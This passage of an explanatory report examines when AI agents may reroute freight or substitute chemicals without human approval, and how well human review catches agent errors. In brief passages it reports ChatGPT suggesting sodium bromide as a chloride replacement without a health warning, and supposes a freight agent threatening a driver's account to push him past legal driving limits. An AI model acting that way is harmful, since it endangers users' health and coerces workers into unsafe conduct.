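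Luechtefeld, Hartung and colleagues reported higher figures in 2018. Their software reached 80–95% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless chemicals) across nine kinds of hazard. Other researchers criticised the method and its data. The animal tests used as the standard do not always give the same result when repeated, so some of a model's apparent error may come from the tests.

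A score's usefulness also depends on how many of the candidates are harmful. Suppose a model catches 80% of harmful chemicals and correctly clears 85% of harmless ones. If 10 of 100 candidates are harmful, it clears about 79, of which 2 (under 3%) are harmful. If all 100 are close relatives of a known hazard and 50 are harmful, it clears about 53, of which 10 (19%) are harmful. Regrettable substitution mostly happens in the second situation, because firms look first at chemicals that resemble the old one.

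A model also predicts only the effects covered by its training data. A model applied only to Opteon 2P50 itself could miss TFA, because TFA forms later. Predictions are useful for rejecting candidates early, but they are weak evidence for approval.

### Sodium bromide instead of salt

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide. According to their case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, he had read about the harms of salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him.

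His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal upper limit is about 7. He became paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave the hospital. The doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold, and he recovered after three weeks of treatment.

The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not tell what he had asked or whether he had ignored a warning. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model then, and newer ones may well respond better.

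Bromide does replace chloride in some products, but the answer was wrong for food, and nobody asked how the bromide would be used before the man began to eat it. A simple toxicity score might not have helped him, because sodium bromide is about as toxic as table salt in single-dose tests on rats. Bromide is dangerous because the body removes it slowly, with a half-life of about 12 days. Someone who takes the same amount every day eventually carries about 17 days' worth (12 ÷ ln 2), and a single-dose test cannot detect that buildup.

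When a firm buys a substitute, several people might ask what it is for, including the supplier's sales staff and the quality manager. The man had no one in those roles to ask him, and he treated a general statement about chemicals as if it qualified the substitute for his particular use.

### Where can software choose without asking?

Software can safely choose among approved alternates. Electronics makers keep lists of approved manufacturers for each component on a circuit board. If one supplier runs out of a capacitor, an agent can order another from the list, but it should not add to the list by itself. Two ceramic capacitors with the same printed rating can lose very different shares of their capacitance when the circuit applies a voltage, so a part that matches in a catalogue may fail on the board.

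Formulations can work the same way. A paint maker might approve a range for each ingredient after testing the extremes and some of the combinations, then let software adjust the recipe within those ranges as prices change. Drug regulators accept a formal version of this under the international guideline ICH Q8, which lets a company propose a "design space", a tested combination of ranges for materials and process settings. Once regulators approve the design space, they do not treat movement within it as a change, but the company has to apply again to go outside it.

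Pharmacists are a familiar example of people, rather than software, making substitutions. The FDA publishes a list of medicines it considers equivalent. Subject to state law, a US pharmacist may usually dispense a listed generic without calling the doctor, unless the doctor has forbidden substitution.

Online grocery shopping has the largest volume of everyday substitutions and is one of the few areas with a public acceptance rate. When an item runs out, Walmart's deep-learning system suggests a replacement based on factors such as size, brand, price and the customer's past choices, and the customer can refuse it. Walmart reported in 2021 that customers accepted more than 95% of its substitutions after it introduced the system.

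The acceptance figure is a vendor's claim, and customers may accept a substitute that is wrong for them, as when someone who needs milk for breakfast takes the wrong kind. Even at 95% acceptance, a million substitutions would include 50,000 refusals. That is tolerable when a refund fixes the problem. A similar error rate would not be tolerable for allergens, because one accepted substitute can put a customer in hospital, so a shop needs a fixed rule that excludes unsafe products before the model ranks the rest. Public error rates are hard to find for software that picks components or paint ingredients. A firm could measure its own by recording how often engineers reverse the software's choices and how often a substituted part later fails.

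### Misuse

Tools that search for safer or cheaper chemicals could also help someone look for dangerous ones or ways around controls on a restricted material. Developers can limit misuse by checking who their customers are, restricting the most sensitive functions to approved users, refusing some requests and recording use. These measures work less well for software that anyone can download and alter.

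Other checks apply when someone tries to obtain the material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, controls listed chemicals and families of chemicals, and countries add export licences and rules on ingredients for drugs and explosives. Suppliers and contract laboratories can also ask who a customer is and what the order is for. In the EU, sellers must report suspicious orders for certain ingredients for explosives within 24 hours. An agent that orders chemicals on a firm's behalf should have to pass the same checks as an employee, and a named person should be responsible for the stated use.

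## Which rerouting decisions must a person take or sign?

Some transport and customs rules require a particular person to make a judgement or sign something each time. Others require the firm to keep a qualified person in charge of the work, but that person need not look at every case. Many rules only hold the company responsible for getting the result right and let it use any tools to do so. A firm can automate a decision completely only if no rule requires a person to make it, sign it or be in charge of the work.

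### At sea

Under regulation V/34-1 of the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, neither the owner, the charterer nor anyone else may stop the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary for safety at sea and to protect the marine environment (quoted by shipinspection.eu). If a routing program sends a ship into a storm, the master can refuse, and the company may not overrule the refusal.

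This protection does not extend to commercial choices. In December 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a dispute over the *Hill Harmony*, a ship that another company had hired with its crew for a period, an arrangement called a time charter. The charterers had told the master to cross the Pacific by the shorter northern route, which a weather-routing service had recommended. He had met heavy weather there before, so he took a more southerly route that added several days. The Lords held that the charterers were entitled to choose the route because the owners had shown no good safety reason for refusing it. If a charterer's software chose the route today, the master would normally have to follow it unless he or she judged it unsafe.

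Carriage contracts also restrict the shipping line (the carrier). Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many bills of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods and evidence of the contract), a carrier may leave the agreed route to save life or property, or for another reasonable purpose. The US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act presumes that a deviation to load or unload cargo is unreasonable unless the carrier proves otherwise. Carriers therefore include clauses in their bills that let them use other routes and ports. These rules bind the carrier as a company, so it could let software decide to divert a ship, provided it could later explain why the diversion was reasonable.

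A cargo owner who wants a different unloading port has to ask the carrier. The carrier usually wants every original bill of lading back first, because anyone still holding one could demand the goods at the old port. An AI agent can draft the request in seconds, but a bank may take days to release the paper originals.

### In the air

US airline rules contain the clearest example of a decision that people must make and sign. *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), allows the captain and an authorised dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, to sign the release for a flight only if both believe it can be made safely. An airline therefore cannot satisfy the rule by showing that its software's forecast was accurate. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority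 to dispatch.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control*, the pilot and the dispatcher also share responsibility for planning the flight and deciding whether to delay it. Once the plane has left, the dispatcher monitors it and must cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned.

These rules apply to scheduled passenger flights, which carry a lot of freight in their holds. Airlines also need named people for "supplemental" operations, which include most all-cargo flights. For these, the airline instead lists each person it authorises to exercise operational control, according to the FAA advisory circular *AC 120 101 CHG 1*. The captain shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations, who may delegate the work but not the responsibility.

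To explain why captains need protection from schedule pressure, the circular also cites the accident report on Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a mechanical failure, killing 88 people. One of the investigators' recommendations was that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule. Software that repeatedly showed a captain the cost of a diversion could exert the same kind of pressure, even if the captain still formally made the decision.

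None of this affects ordinary freight bookings. No rule requires a person to approve the change when a forwarder's AI agent moves a crate from Tuesday's flight to Wednesday's, and the captain and dispatcher still decide whether Wednesday's flight departs.

### Trucks and dangerous goods

Choosing another truck also requires no action by a person, as long as the goods are not hazardous. But the firm has to be careful about what its AI agent writes, because US regulations forbid carriers, shippers, receivers and freight brokers to coerce a driver into breaking safety rules, for example by threatening to withhold future work. If a driver says he has reached his legal limit on driving hours, and the agent replies that he will lose the account if the delivery is late, the firm may have broken the rule without any employee knowing about the exchange.

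The rules are stricter for dangerous goods, because the shipper must certify that it has correctly classified, packed, marked and labelled them. Under section 172.204 of the US hazardous materials regulations, a principal, officer, partner or employee of the shipper or its agent must sign this certification. The same section allows a signature by typewriter or "other mechanical means", so a system could presumably print an authorised employee's name on each document. The rule therefore requires a person to vouch for the certification, but it is less clear whether that person must read each one. European road rules also require most firms that ship or carry dangerous goods to appoint a safety adviser who has passed an examination.

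Changing the mode of transport usually requires new documents. A declaration made for a sea voyage is not enough for a flight, and the quantity limits also change. For many highly flammable solvents, the limit is 60 litres per package even on a cargo aircraft, so the paint factory's supplier could not send its usual 200-litre drums by air.

Route restrictions mostly apply to the carrier. US rules require trucks with placarded hazardous loads to avoid heavily populated areas, tunnels and narrow streets unless there is no practicable alternative, and "operating convenience" does not count as a reason. European authorities classify tunnels from A to E. Many flammable solvents may pass through a category D tunnel in drums but not in a tank truck, and may not use a category E tunnel at all. A program can apply such limits on its own, but only if somebody has recorded how the solvent is packed.

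### At the border

Section 1484 of Title 19 of the US Code requires the importer to use reasonable care when it declares the goods, their tariff classification and their value. It requires only that a company be responsible for this. An importer that handles its own customs paperwork does not need a licence, according to eCFR's *Customs Brokers*. The paint factory could therefore let its own software prepare and file the papers for a new port, but it would have to be able to show that it had taken reasonable care.

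A firm that does the same work for others needs a customs broker's licence. Software cannot fill the broker's role, because an individual broker has to be a US citizen, be at least 21, have good moral character and score at least 75% in an examination. A company can hold a licence if at least one of its officers is a broker, and it loses the licence after 120 days without one.

The licensed person must exercise "responsible supervision and control" but need not check every entry. To judge this supervision, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US customs agency, may consider how often it rejects the firm's filings, how often a licensed broker audits employees' work, and whether the firm has enough licensed brokers for the complexity of its business. The factors mention employees but never software, and they give CBP little guidance on whether one broker would still be enough if an AI system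 allowed that broker to oversee a hundred times as many entries.

CBP directly addressed AI in a ruling of January 16, 2026. It concerned an unnamed foreign online platform that had no broker's licence and charged importers for several services. The table is based on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*.

| What the platform did | Allowed without a licence? |
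|---|---|
| Connected importers with licensed brokers | Yes, within limits |
| Scanned shipping documents and pre-filled customs entries | No |
| Used AI to suggest six-digit tariff codes as general information | Yes |
| Used AI to suggest eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had hired a broker through the platform | No |
| Submitted importers' identity forms | No |

The number of digits matters because countries share the first six digits of a tariff code, while the US sets its duty rates at eight. A longer code is close to what goes on the customs form. *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) says that more detailed suggestions may still be permissible if the tool gives only general guidance, works independently of any broker service and carries a meaningful disclaimer. CBP limited document scanning more strictly, reasoning that selecting data for an entry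 is itself customs business, even if nobody files the entry.

The ruling does not limit tariff classification to people. The platform's problem was that it lacked a licence, and a licensed broker could use similar software under supervision. An importer could probably also use it for its own goods, although the ruling may leave some doubt if an outside vendor hosts the tool and extracts the data. CBP also found that the platform may have broken a rule that customs business must take place within US customs territory, which could become a problem for vendors that run agents from abroad.

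If only the port changes, it may be possible to postpone the customs entry. A carrier may move goods "in bond", meaning under customs control and before duty is paid, and can file the entry for this movement without a broker's licence. If a ship bound for one US port unloads at another, a truck can take the sealed containers to the original port, where the importer's usual broker completes the import.

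### What changes with a new port or supplier?

A new port brings new companies into the transaction, and any of them may be under sanctions. The US Treasury lists sanctioned ships as well as people and firms, and it also treats a company as blocked if listed parties own half or more of it. An AI agent that finds cheap space on another ship has to check the ship, its owner, the terminal and the forwarder, and should check them again just before booking because the list can change overnight.

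Rerouting goods can make the importer lose a lower tariff, even though it does not normally change their origin, which depends on where they were made. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, goods that pass through another country must stay under customs control there and undergo no processing beyond steps such as unloading and reloading. If a foreign warehouse on the new route cannot prove this, a duty-free shipment may become subject to duty. The cost formula described earlier would have to include this duty in the cost of that route.

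A new supplier changes much more. Solvent from a factory in another country has a different origin and may face a different tariff. Anti-dumping duties, which governments charge on goods they consider unfairly cheap, can differ even between two producers in the same country. The new supplier's own suppliers matter too. Since 2022, US customs has presumed that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, involve forced labour, and it bars them unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. From December 2027, the EU will ban products made with forced labour.

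The law does not require a person to do these checks. Software can compare names with a sanctions list better than a clerk can, but it can confuse two companies with similar names. Tracing a chemical back through three suppliers depends on documents the firm may not have. A sensible guardrail would limit the agent to suppliers and carriers that have already passed the checks, and make it repeat any that can go out of date.

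### Is logistics AI "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, and the closest to freight is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The annex does not list shipping, air freight or rail.

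The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions. The system must itself protect people or property from physical harm, which excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises. The user must also be an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical. For road traffic, that means a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems.

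An ordinary rerouting agent meets neither condition, because it chooses transport to save time or money and its user is a shipper or logistics company. The entry covers roads and not waterways, so an AI that schedules ships would fall outside it even at a port that the government has identified as critical.

The examples in the draft are not entirely consistent. The Commission excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow, partly because traffic systems can function without it. Yet it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, while noting that bridge managers do not need it. The second system seems to be included because it protects people from a collapse. The Commission also excludes the traffic platform because it does not directly trigger changes in traffic management. A rerouting agent that books without approval does act directly, but it only moves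 one firm's goods and does not control the traffic around them.

Two related uses could still be high-risk. AI embedded in regulated products, including aircraft and rail systems, may fall under Annex I of the Act. The employment entry in Annex III could also apply to a transport company's own drivers. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of assigning shifts to the most punctual workers. A system that reroutes a load and then assigns it to the most punctual driver may therefore be high-risk. A system that ranks trucking companies by punctuality probably is not, though one that ranks self-employed drivers with one truck each is harder to classify.

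These readings could change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a draft issued for feedback. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably start from them.

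Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

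Article 14 therefore requires human oversight but not prior approval of each decision. Approval by exception could satisfy it if the overseer had enough information and time to intervene. The Act is stricter about some other uses. For example, police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from a system that searches recorded images for faces. The Commission describes this restriction as additional to Article 14.

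The high-risk rules do not apply yet. A regulation of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a freight company that uses AI to assign drivers may be able to keep its old system for years without meeting the rules.

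Since August 2, 2026, people in the EU have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty already applies to ordinary freight agents, so if the paint factory's agent phones a trucking company for a quote, the dispatcher should be told that the caller is software.

### What contracts reserve to people

For everyday rerouting, contracts and company rules often restrict software more than the law does. Most firms specify which employees can approve which commitments. A junior planner might be allowed to spend $5,000 on extra freight, a manager $50,000 and a director more, and the firm can set a similar limit for its AI agent. It then has to decide whether the limit applies to each booking or to the whole disruption. If it applies to each booking, an agent with a $5,000 limit could make ten bookings of $4,900 for the same late order.

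Customers may also want to approve the carrier. A shipper's contract with a freight broker or 4PL company often forbids passing the load to another carrier without the shipper's consent. The shipper may have checked the first carrier's insurance and safety record, or may fear theft by a firm that only pretends to own trucks. The shipper can consent to each change separately or approve a list of carriers in advance, like a list of approved alternates for materials.

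The sales contract determines which party may reroute the goods. If the seller has agreed to arrange and pay for the voyage, the buyer's agent cannot book another ship on its own, and neither can the seller's agent if the buyer arranges the voyage. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once it receives the right documents, often names the ports. If the bill of lading shows a different port, the bank can refuse to pay until the buyer agrees to the change.

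The widely used Institute Cargo Clauses also require a cargo owner who changes the destination to notify the insurer promptly and agree new terms. Cover continues if the carrier deviates for reasons outside the owner's control. An agent could send the notice itself, but there is a risk that nobody has connected it to the insurance policy, which may be in a filing system the transport team never uses.

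### Which reroutings can software make alone?

The table lists some ordinary changes, assuming that the contracts allow them and that the goods are harmless unless stated otherwise.

| Change | What the law still requires |
|---|---|
| Move a dock or truck appointment | No human act |
| Give a domestic load to another trucking company | No human act; the company must use a carrier with legal authority to operate |
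| Book the next containers on another sailing | No human act; the company must check for sanctions |
| Switch a later order from sea to rail | No human act; the company must correct the customs papers if the border crossing changes |
| Unload at another port in the same country | The carrier's agreement; a licensed broker's supervision if a broker files the customs entry |
| Send flammable goods by air instead of sea | A new declaration in the name of an authorised person |
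| Buy from a supplier in another country | No human act; the company must check origin, tariff, sanctions and forced labour again |

Most of the work that C.H. Robinson and FourKites describe, such as following up on missed pickups and arranging appointments, belongs in the first two rows. Legal requirements are therefore only a small part of why many firms still want a planner to approve a new carrier or port. These firms could remove that approval now for a large share of their shipments, and whether they should depends mainly on how many mistakes the planner catches.

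## Does human approval catch the errors?

A planner who reviews an AI agent's proposals can err by accepting a bad one or overruling a good one. There is older evidence on overruling, because shops and warehouses have long used software that recommends what to stock or how to pack it, and have usually let staff ignore the recommendations.

### When managers overrule the software

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants could override it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and left the decision to the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

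The average combines opposite effects, since overrides raised profit for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that cars need more parts as they age, so a merchant may expect a part for a recent model to sell better next year, while the software has only a short sales history to work from. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of the relevant information.

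At Alibaba's warehouses, packing workers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, explain that some workers knew a better solution than the software, while others found the instructions too awkward to follow exactly. The researchers built a new version that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and packing them took 4.5% less time. The researchers did not test what would happen if workers had to obey the software. Similarly, if a freight company's planners keep refusing the same rail terminal, the company could find out why and add the reason to the optimiser's limits.

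Fildes and colleagues (2009) analysed demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that large manual adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones tended to make them worse. People probably make large changes because they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or a lot of uncertainty, and made them worse when under pressure from others in the business.

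People sometimes override software recommendations for no obvious reason. The store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) often put off ordering when the software recommended an order, and rushed to order when it recommended none. A planner with the same habits would do more harm by overriding a good rerouting system than a bad one.

### Students supervising an AI

In these studies people overruled conventional software. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested supervision of a language model in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant played up to three games, managing the stock of one fashion product under a different arrangement each time. A standard formula recommended an order, and in some arrangements the language model, Gemini 3 Flash, could accept or change it. A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer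 without ever holding leftover stock.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The AI alone | 0.482 |
| The AI, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who decided each order themselves with the AI's advice did about 11% better than the AI alone. Occasional human guidance brought no improvement over the AI alone. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they note that better ways of giving guidance might change the result.

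The participants helped most clearly when orders went missing. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and recommended ordering too little. The AI did not always notice this, but participants did and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and expected blazers to sell less in summer. The paint factory's planner could help in the same way by noticing that the "late" solvent was never loaded.

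A working planner would find it harder to match these results, because each participant had only one product to think about and the score did not account for the time they spent. Baek and colleagues also found that the benefit varied between games. In one game, where the AI was already strong, the estimated average benefit was slightly negative, though not statistically distinguishable from zero.

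Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

There is little evidence from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks. The best recent experiments on agents use programmers and students, so their results may not carry over to freight planners.

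### Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines has used AI with prior human approval since a trial in 2020. The Flyways software, from the start-up Air Space Intelligence, predicts weather and air traffic and suggests routes to the airline's dispatchers, who decide which to use.

During Alaska Airlines' six-month trial, Flyways found shorter, fuel-saving routes for 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to Alaska Business Magazine. If there was one recommendation per flight, about one flight in five took a route the software suggested. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* reports that acceptance stayed at around 30% after the trial. Fortune (2021) reports that the trial saved 5.3 minutes per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel, for an airline that burned about 750 million gallons a year before the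 pandemic.

Later figures for fuel savings vary. Time reports savings of 1.6 million gallons over a year, or about 0.2% of the airline's usual consumption. Alaska Air Group's *2024 Corporate Impact Report* gives just over 900,000 gallons for 2024. Taxiing on one engine saved 3.1 million gallons that year. In *Reducing Carbon Emissions*, the group reports that all its fuel-efficiency measures together saved 9.3 million gallons in 2025. Alaska Airlines advertises savings of 3–5% on its website, but only for flights of more than four hours.

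The latest figures come from NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), which reports Alaska Airlines' claim that Flyways saves roughly a million gallons of fuel and tens of thousands of flying hours a year. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because a Boeing 737 burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is closer to 1,250 hours. The hours may include something other than shorter flights.

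All the savings figures come from the airline, which does not seem to have published how it calculated them. They are still better evidence than most vendors' claims, because they cover years of real flights and include an acceptance rate. But that rate does not show how many errors the dispatchers caught. They may have rejected two thirds of the suggestions because the software had missed turbulence, or because they were busy.

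If the rejected routes were as good as the accepted ones, the airline could have saved about a million more gallons of fuel during the trial. The dispatchers prevented losses that no report mentions if those routes were bad. The airline could find out by replaying rejected routes against the weather and traffic that followed. Bret Peyton, who manages its operations control, told Rose that the dispatchers were sceptical at first but were persuaded once they saw results. The published figures can't confirm whether their trust is justified.

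### Errors that look fine

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid, who were still watching the instruments.

AI agents produce a similar problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some saw evidence of the defect but misread it, and many made general checks that could not have revealed it.

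A booking for the wrong grade of solvent looks correct when the carrier confirms it, the price is under the cap, and the arrival date is acceptable. A planner will catch the error only by comparing the grade with the recipe, so the approval screen should show both.

A better display may not be enough to help people catch more errors, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the usual long record of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

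The clearest data on how often people catch AI errors comes from a laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Those percentages may be too high if some errors were never noticed by anyone. The agents also checked one another's work and often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense.

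### Too many alerts and too little practice

Approval by exception gives the planner fewer cases to review, but the system may still refer too many harmless ones. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on another task while responding to alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. Suppose an agent refers 100 shipments a day and 25 of them have real problems. A planner who behaves like most of those students, and cannot tell at a glance which problems are real, would look into about 25 shipments and find about six of the 25 real problems.

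Planners can also lose the skill that makes their approval useful. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave some an ordinary AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Compared with students who never had the chatbot, these students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

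The students were still learning, but experienced professionals may be affected too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused part of the fall. A logistics firm could reduce the risk by having planners work out some reroutes themselves before they see the agent's proposal.

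### When does review pay?

Reviewing a proposal pays for itself, on average, if

*c* × *e* × *L* > *R* + *D*.

Here *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *e* is the agent's error rate and *L* is the average loss from an error. *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *D* is the average cost of delay while the proposal waits. The rule assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss.

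In an invented example, a freight agent makes a $50,000 mistake in 2% of its reroutes. A planner's review costs $30, and waiting for the planner costs $400 on average, mainly because space on a train or truck sometimes sells out.

| Errors caught | Error rate | Benefit per reroute | Cost per reroute | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | $600 | $430 | $170 gain |
| 30% | 2% | $300 | $430 | $130 loss |
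| 60% | 1% | $300 | $430 | $130 loss |

If the model has a 2% error rate, the planner has to catch at least 43% of the errors for review to break even. If a newer model halves the error rate, the planner has to catch at least 86% of them.

The planner will probably catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this pattern in 2005 among volunteers searching for objects in images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The value of review can therefore fall faster than the error rate, so a firm that measured the catch rate in the agent's first month should measure it again later.

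The rule also leaves out good proposals that the reviewer overrules. Suppose each unnecessary change costs $10,000. If the planner in the first row makes one in 2% of the cases where the proposal was correct, these changes cost an average of $196 per reroute (0.98 × 0.02 × $10,000), turning the $170 gain into a $26 loss. Even a careful reviewer can cost money this way, as the car-parts merchants did on mature products.

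Few firms know what share of the AI's errors their planners catch. Managers in the RELEX survey preferred AI that only recommends, but that is not evidence that they would spot a bad recommendation. A firm can measure the share by planting known errors among real proposals and counting how many the planner rejects, with a safeguard that stops the planted errors from reaching a carrier. Airport security uses the same method when it inserts images of weapons into luggage scans.

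### Losses too large to average

An average is a poor guide when a loss is rare but enormous. If one reroute in 10,000 put a flammable solvent on a plane as ordinary cargo, and the resulting fire cost $20 million, the expected loss would be $2,000 per reroute. But the firm doesn't know the true rate. After 1,000 reroutes without such a mistake, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), so the expected loss could be as high as $60,000 per reroute.

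Even an accurate average would not be enough to decide the question. A firm that goes bankrupt cannot make up the loss on later shipments, and savings on freight do not compensate an injured crew. If an action is irreversible, the firm cannot use what it learns afterwards to correct it, which is a reason to gather more information before acting.

Prior approval may not stop this kind of rare error, because it is the kind planners are least likely to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' mistakes, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. Closer supervision may help with a few dangerous actions. For ordinary bookings, it would use up much of the time the agent saves, and a person watching hundreds of routine steps would also struggle to stay attentive.

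A fixed rule is a better first defence against the cargo fire. The booking software should refuse any air shipment that has no safety data sheet, and any whose sheet lists a flammable liquid until an authorised person has completed the declaration. Completing it requires the person to supply a fact, which is harder to do without thinking than pressing "approve".

### Five ways to arrange approval

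A firm can combine several of the designs below. The evidence for them is uneven, and none of it comes from a trial with freight agents.

| Design | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above a threshold | A person decides the larger or less certain cases | Indirect, from studies of forecasts |
| Random audits | A person checks a random sample | A field trial with people, not AI |
| Reversible actions | The agent acts, and a person can undo it for a limited time | Mainly arithmetic |
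| Second reviewer | Two people or systems check the same proposal | Experiment found no benefit from a second person |
| Stop control | A person or rule halts the agent | Hospital trial found fewer errors but some harmful delays |

Thresholds are attractive because they direct the planner's time to the decisions where *L* is largest. The forecasting studies support them only indirectly, by showing that people add more when they have a strong reason to step in. It also matters which quantity the threshold applies to. In the solvent case, a limit on freight spending let through a cheap reroute that risked an expensive factory shutdown. A threshold on the possible loss would have sent it to the planner. The spending cap that worked in the Beer Game limited the agents' orders without a reviewer, so it is not evidence for human approval.

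Random audits show a firm how often the agent is wrong in cases that nobody would otherwise check. They need a large sample, because a planner who audits 50 reroutes with a 2% error rate can expect to find only one error. An audit of 500 that finds ten errors puts the true rate between about 1% and 4%. Olken (2007) found in a field experiment in Indonesia that telling villages to expect an audit reduced missing spending on road projects by eight percentage points. Those audits worked because officials feared being caught, so a firm should not expect the same effect on software and should use audits mainly to measure *e*.

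In the freight example, making actions reversible is worth more than doubling the planner's catch rate from 30% to 60%. Suppose the agent books the train immediately, the carrier allows cancellation for $1,000 within a day, and the planner reviews the booking before then. This removes the $400 cost of delay. If the planner catches only 30% of the errors, cancellations cost an average of $6 per reroute (0.30 × 0.02 × $1,000). Review then costs $36 in total and brings a benefit of $300, whereas the same planner lost money under prior approval. This works only if the goods haven't moved and the planner meets the cancellation deadline.

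Adding a second reviewer may not catch more errors. If two people each independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But in a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, which used an automated aid that sometimes failed, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported events, so the awareness of this bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for may only partly help.

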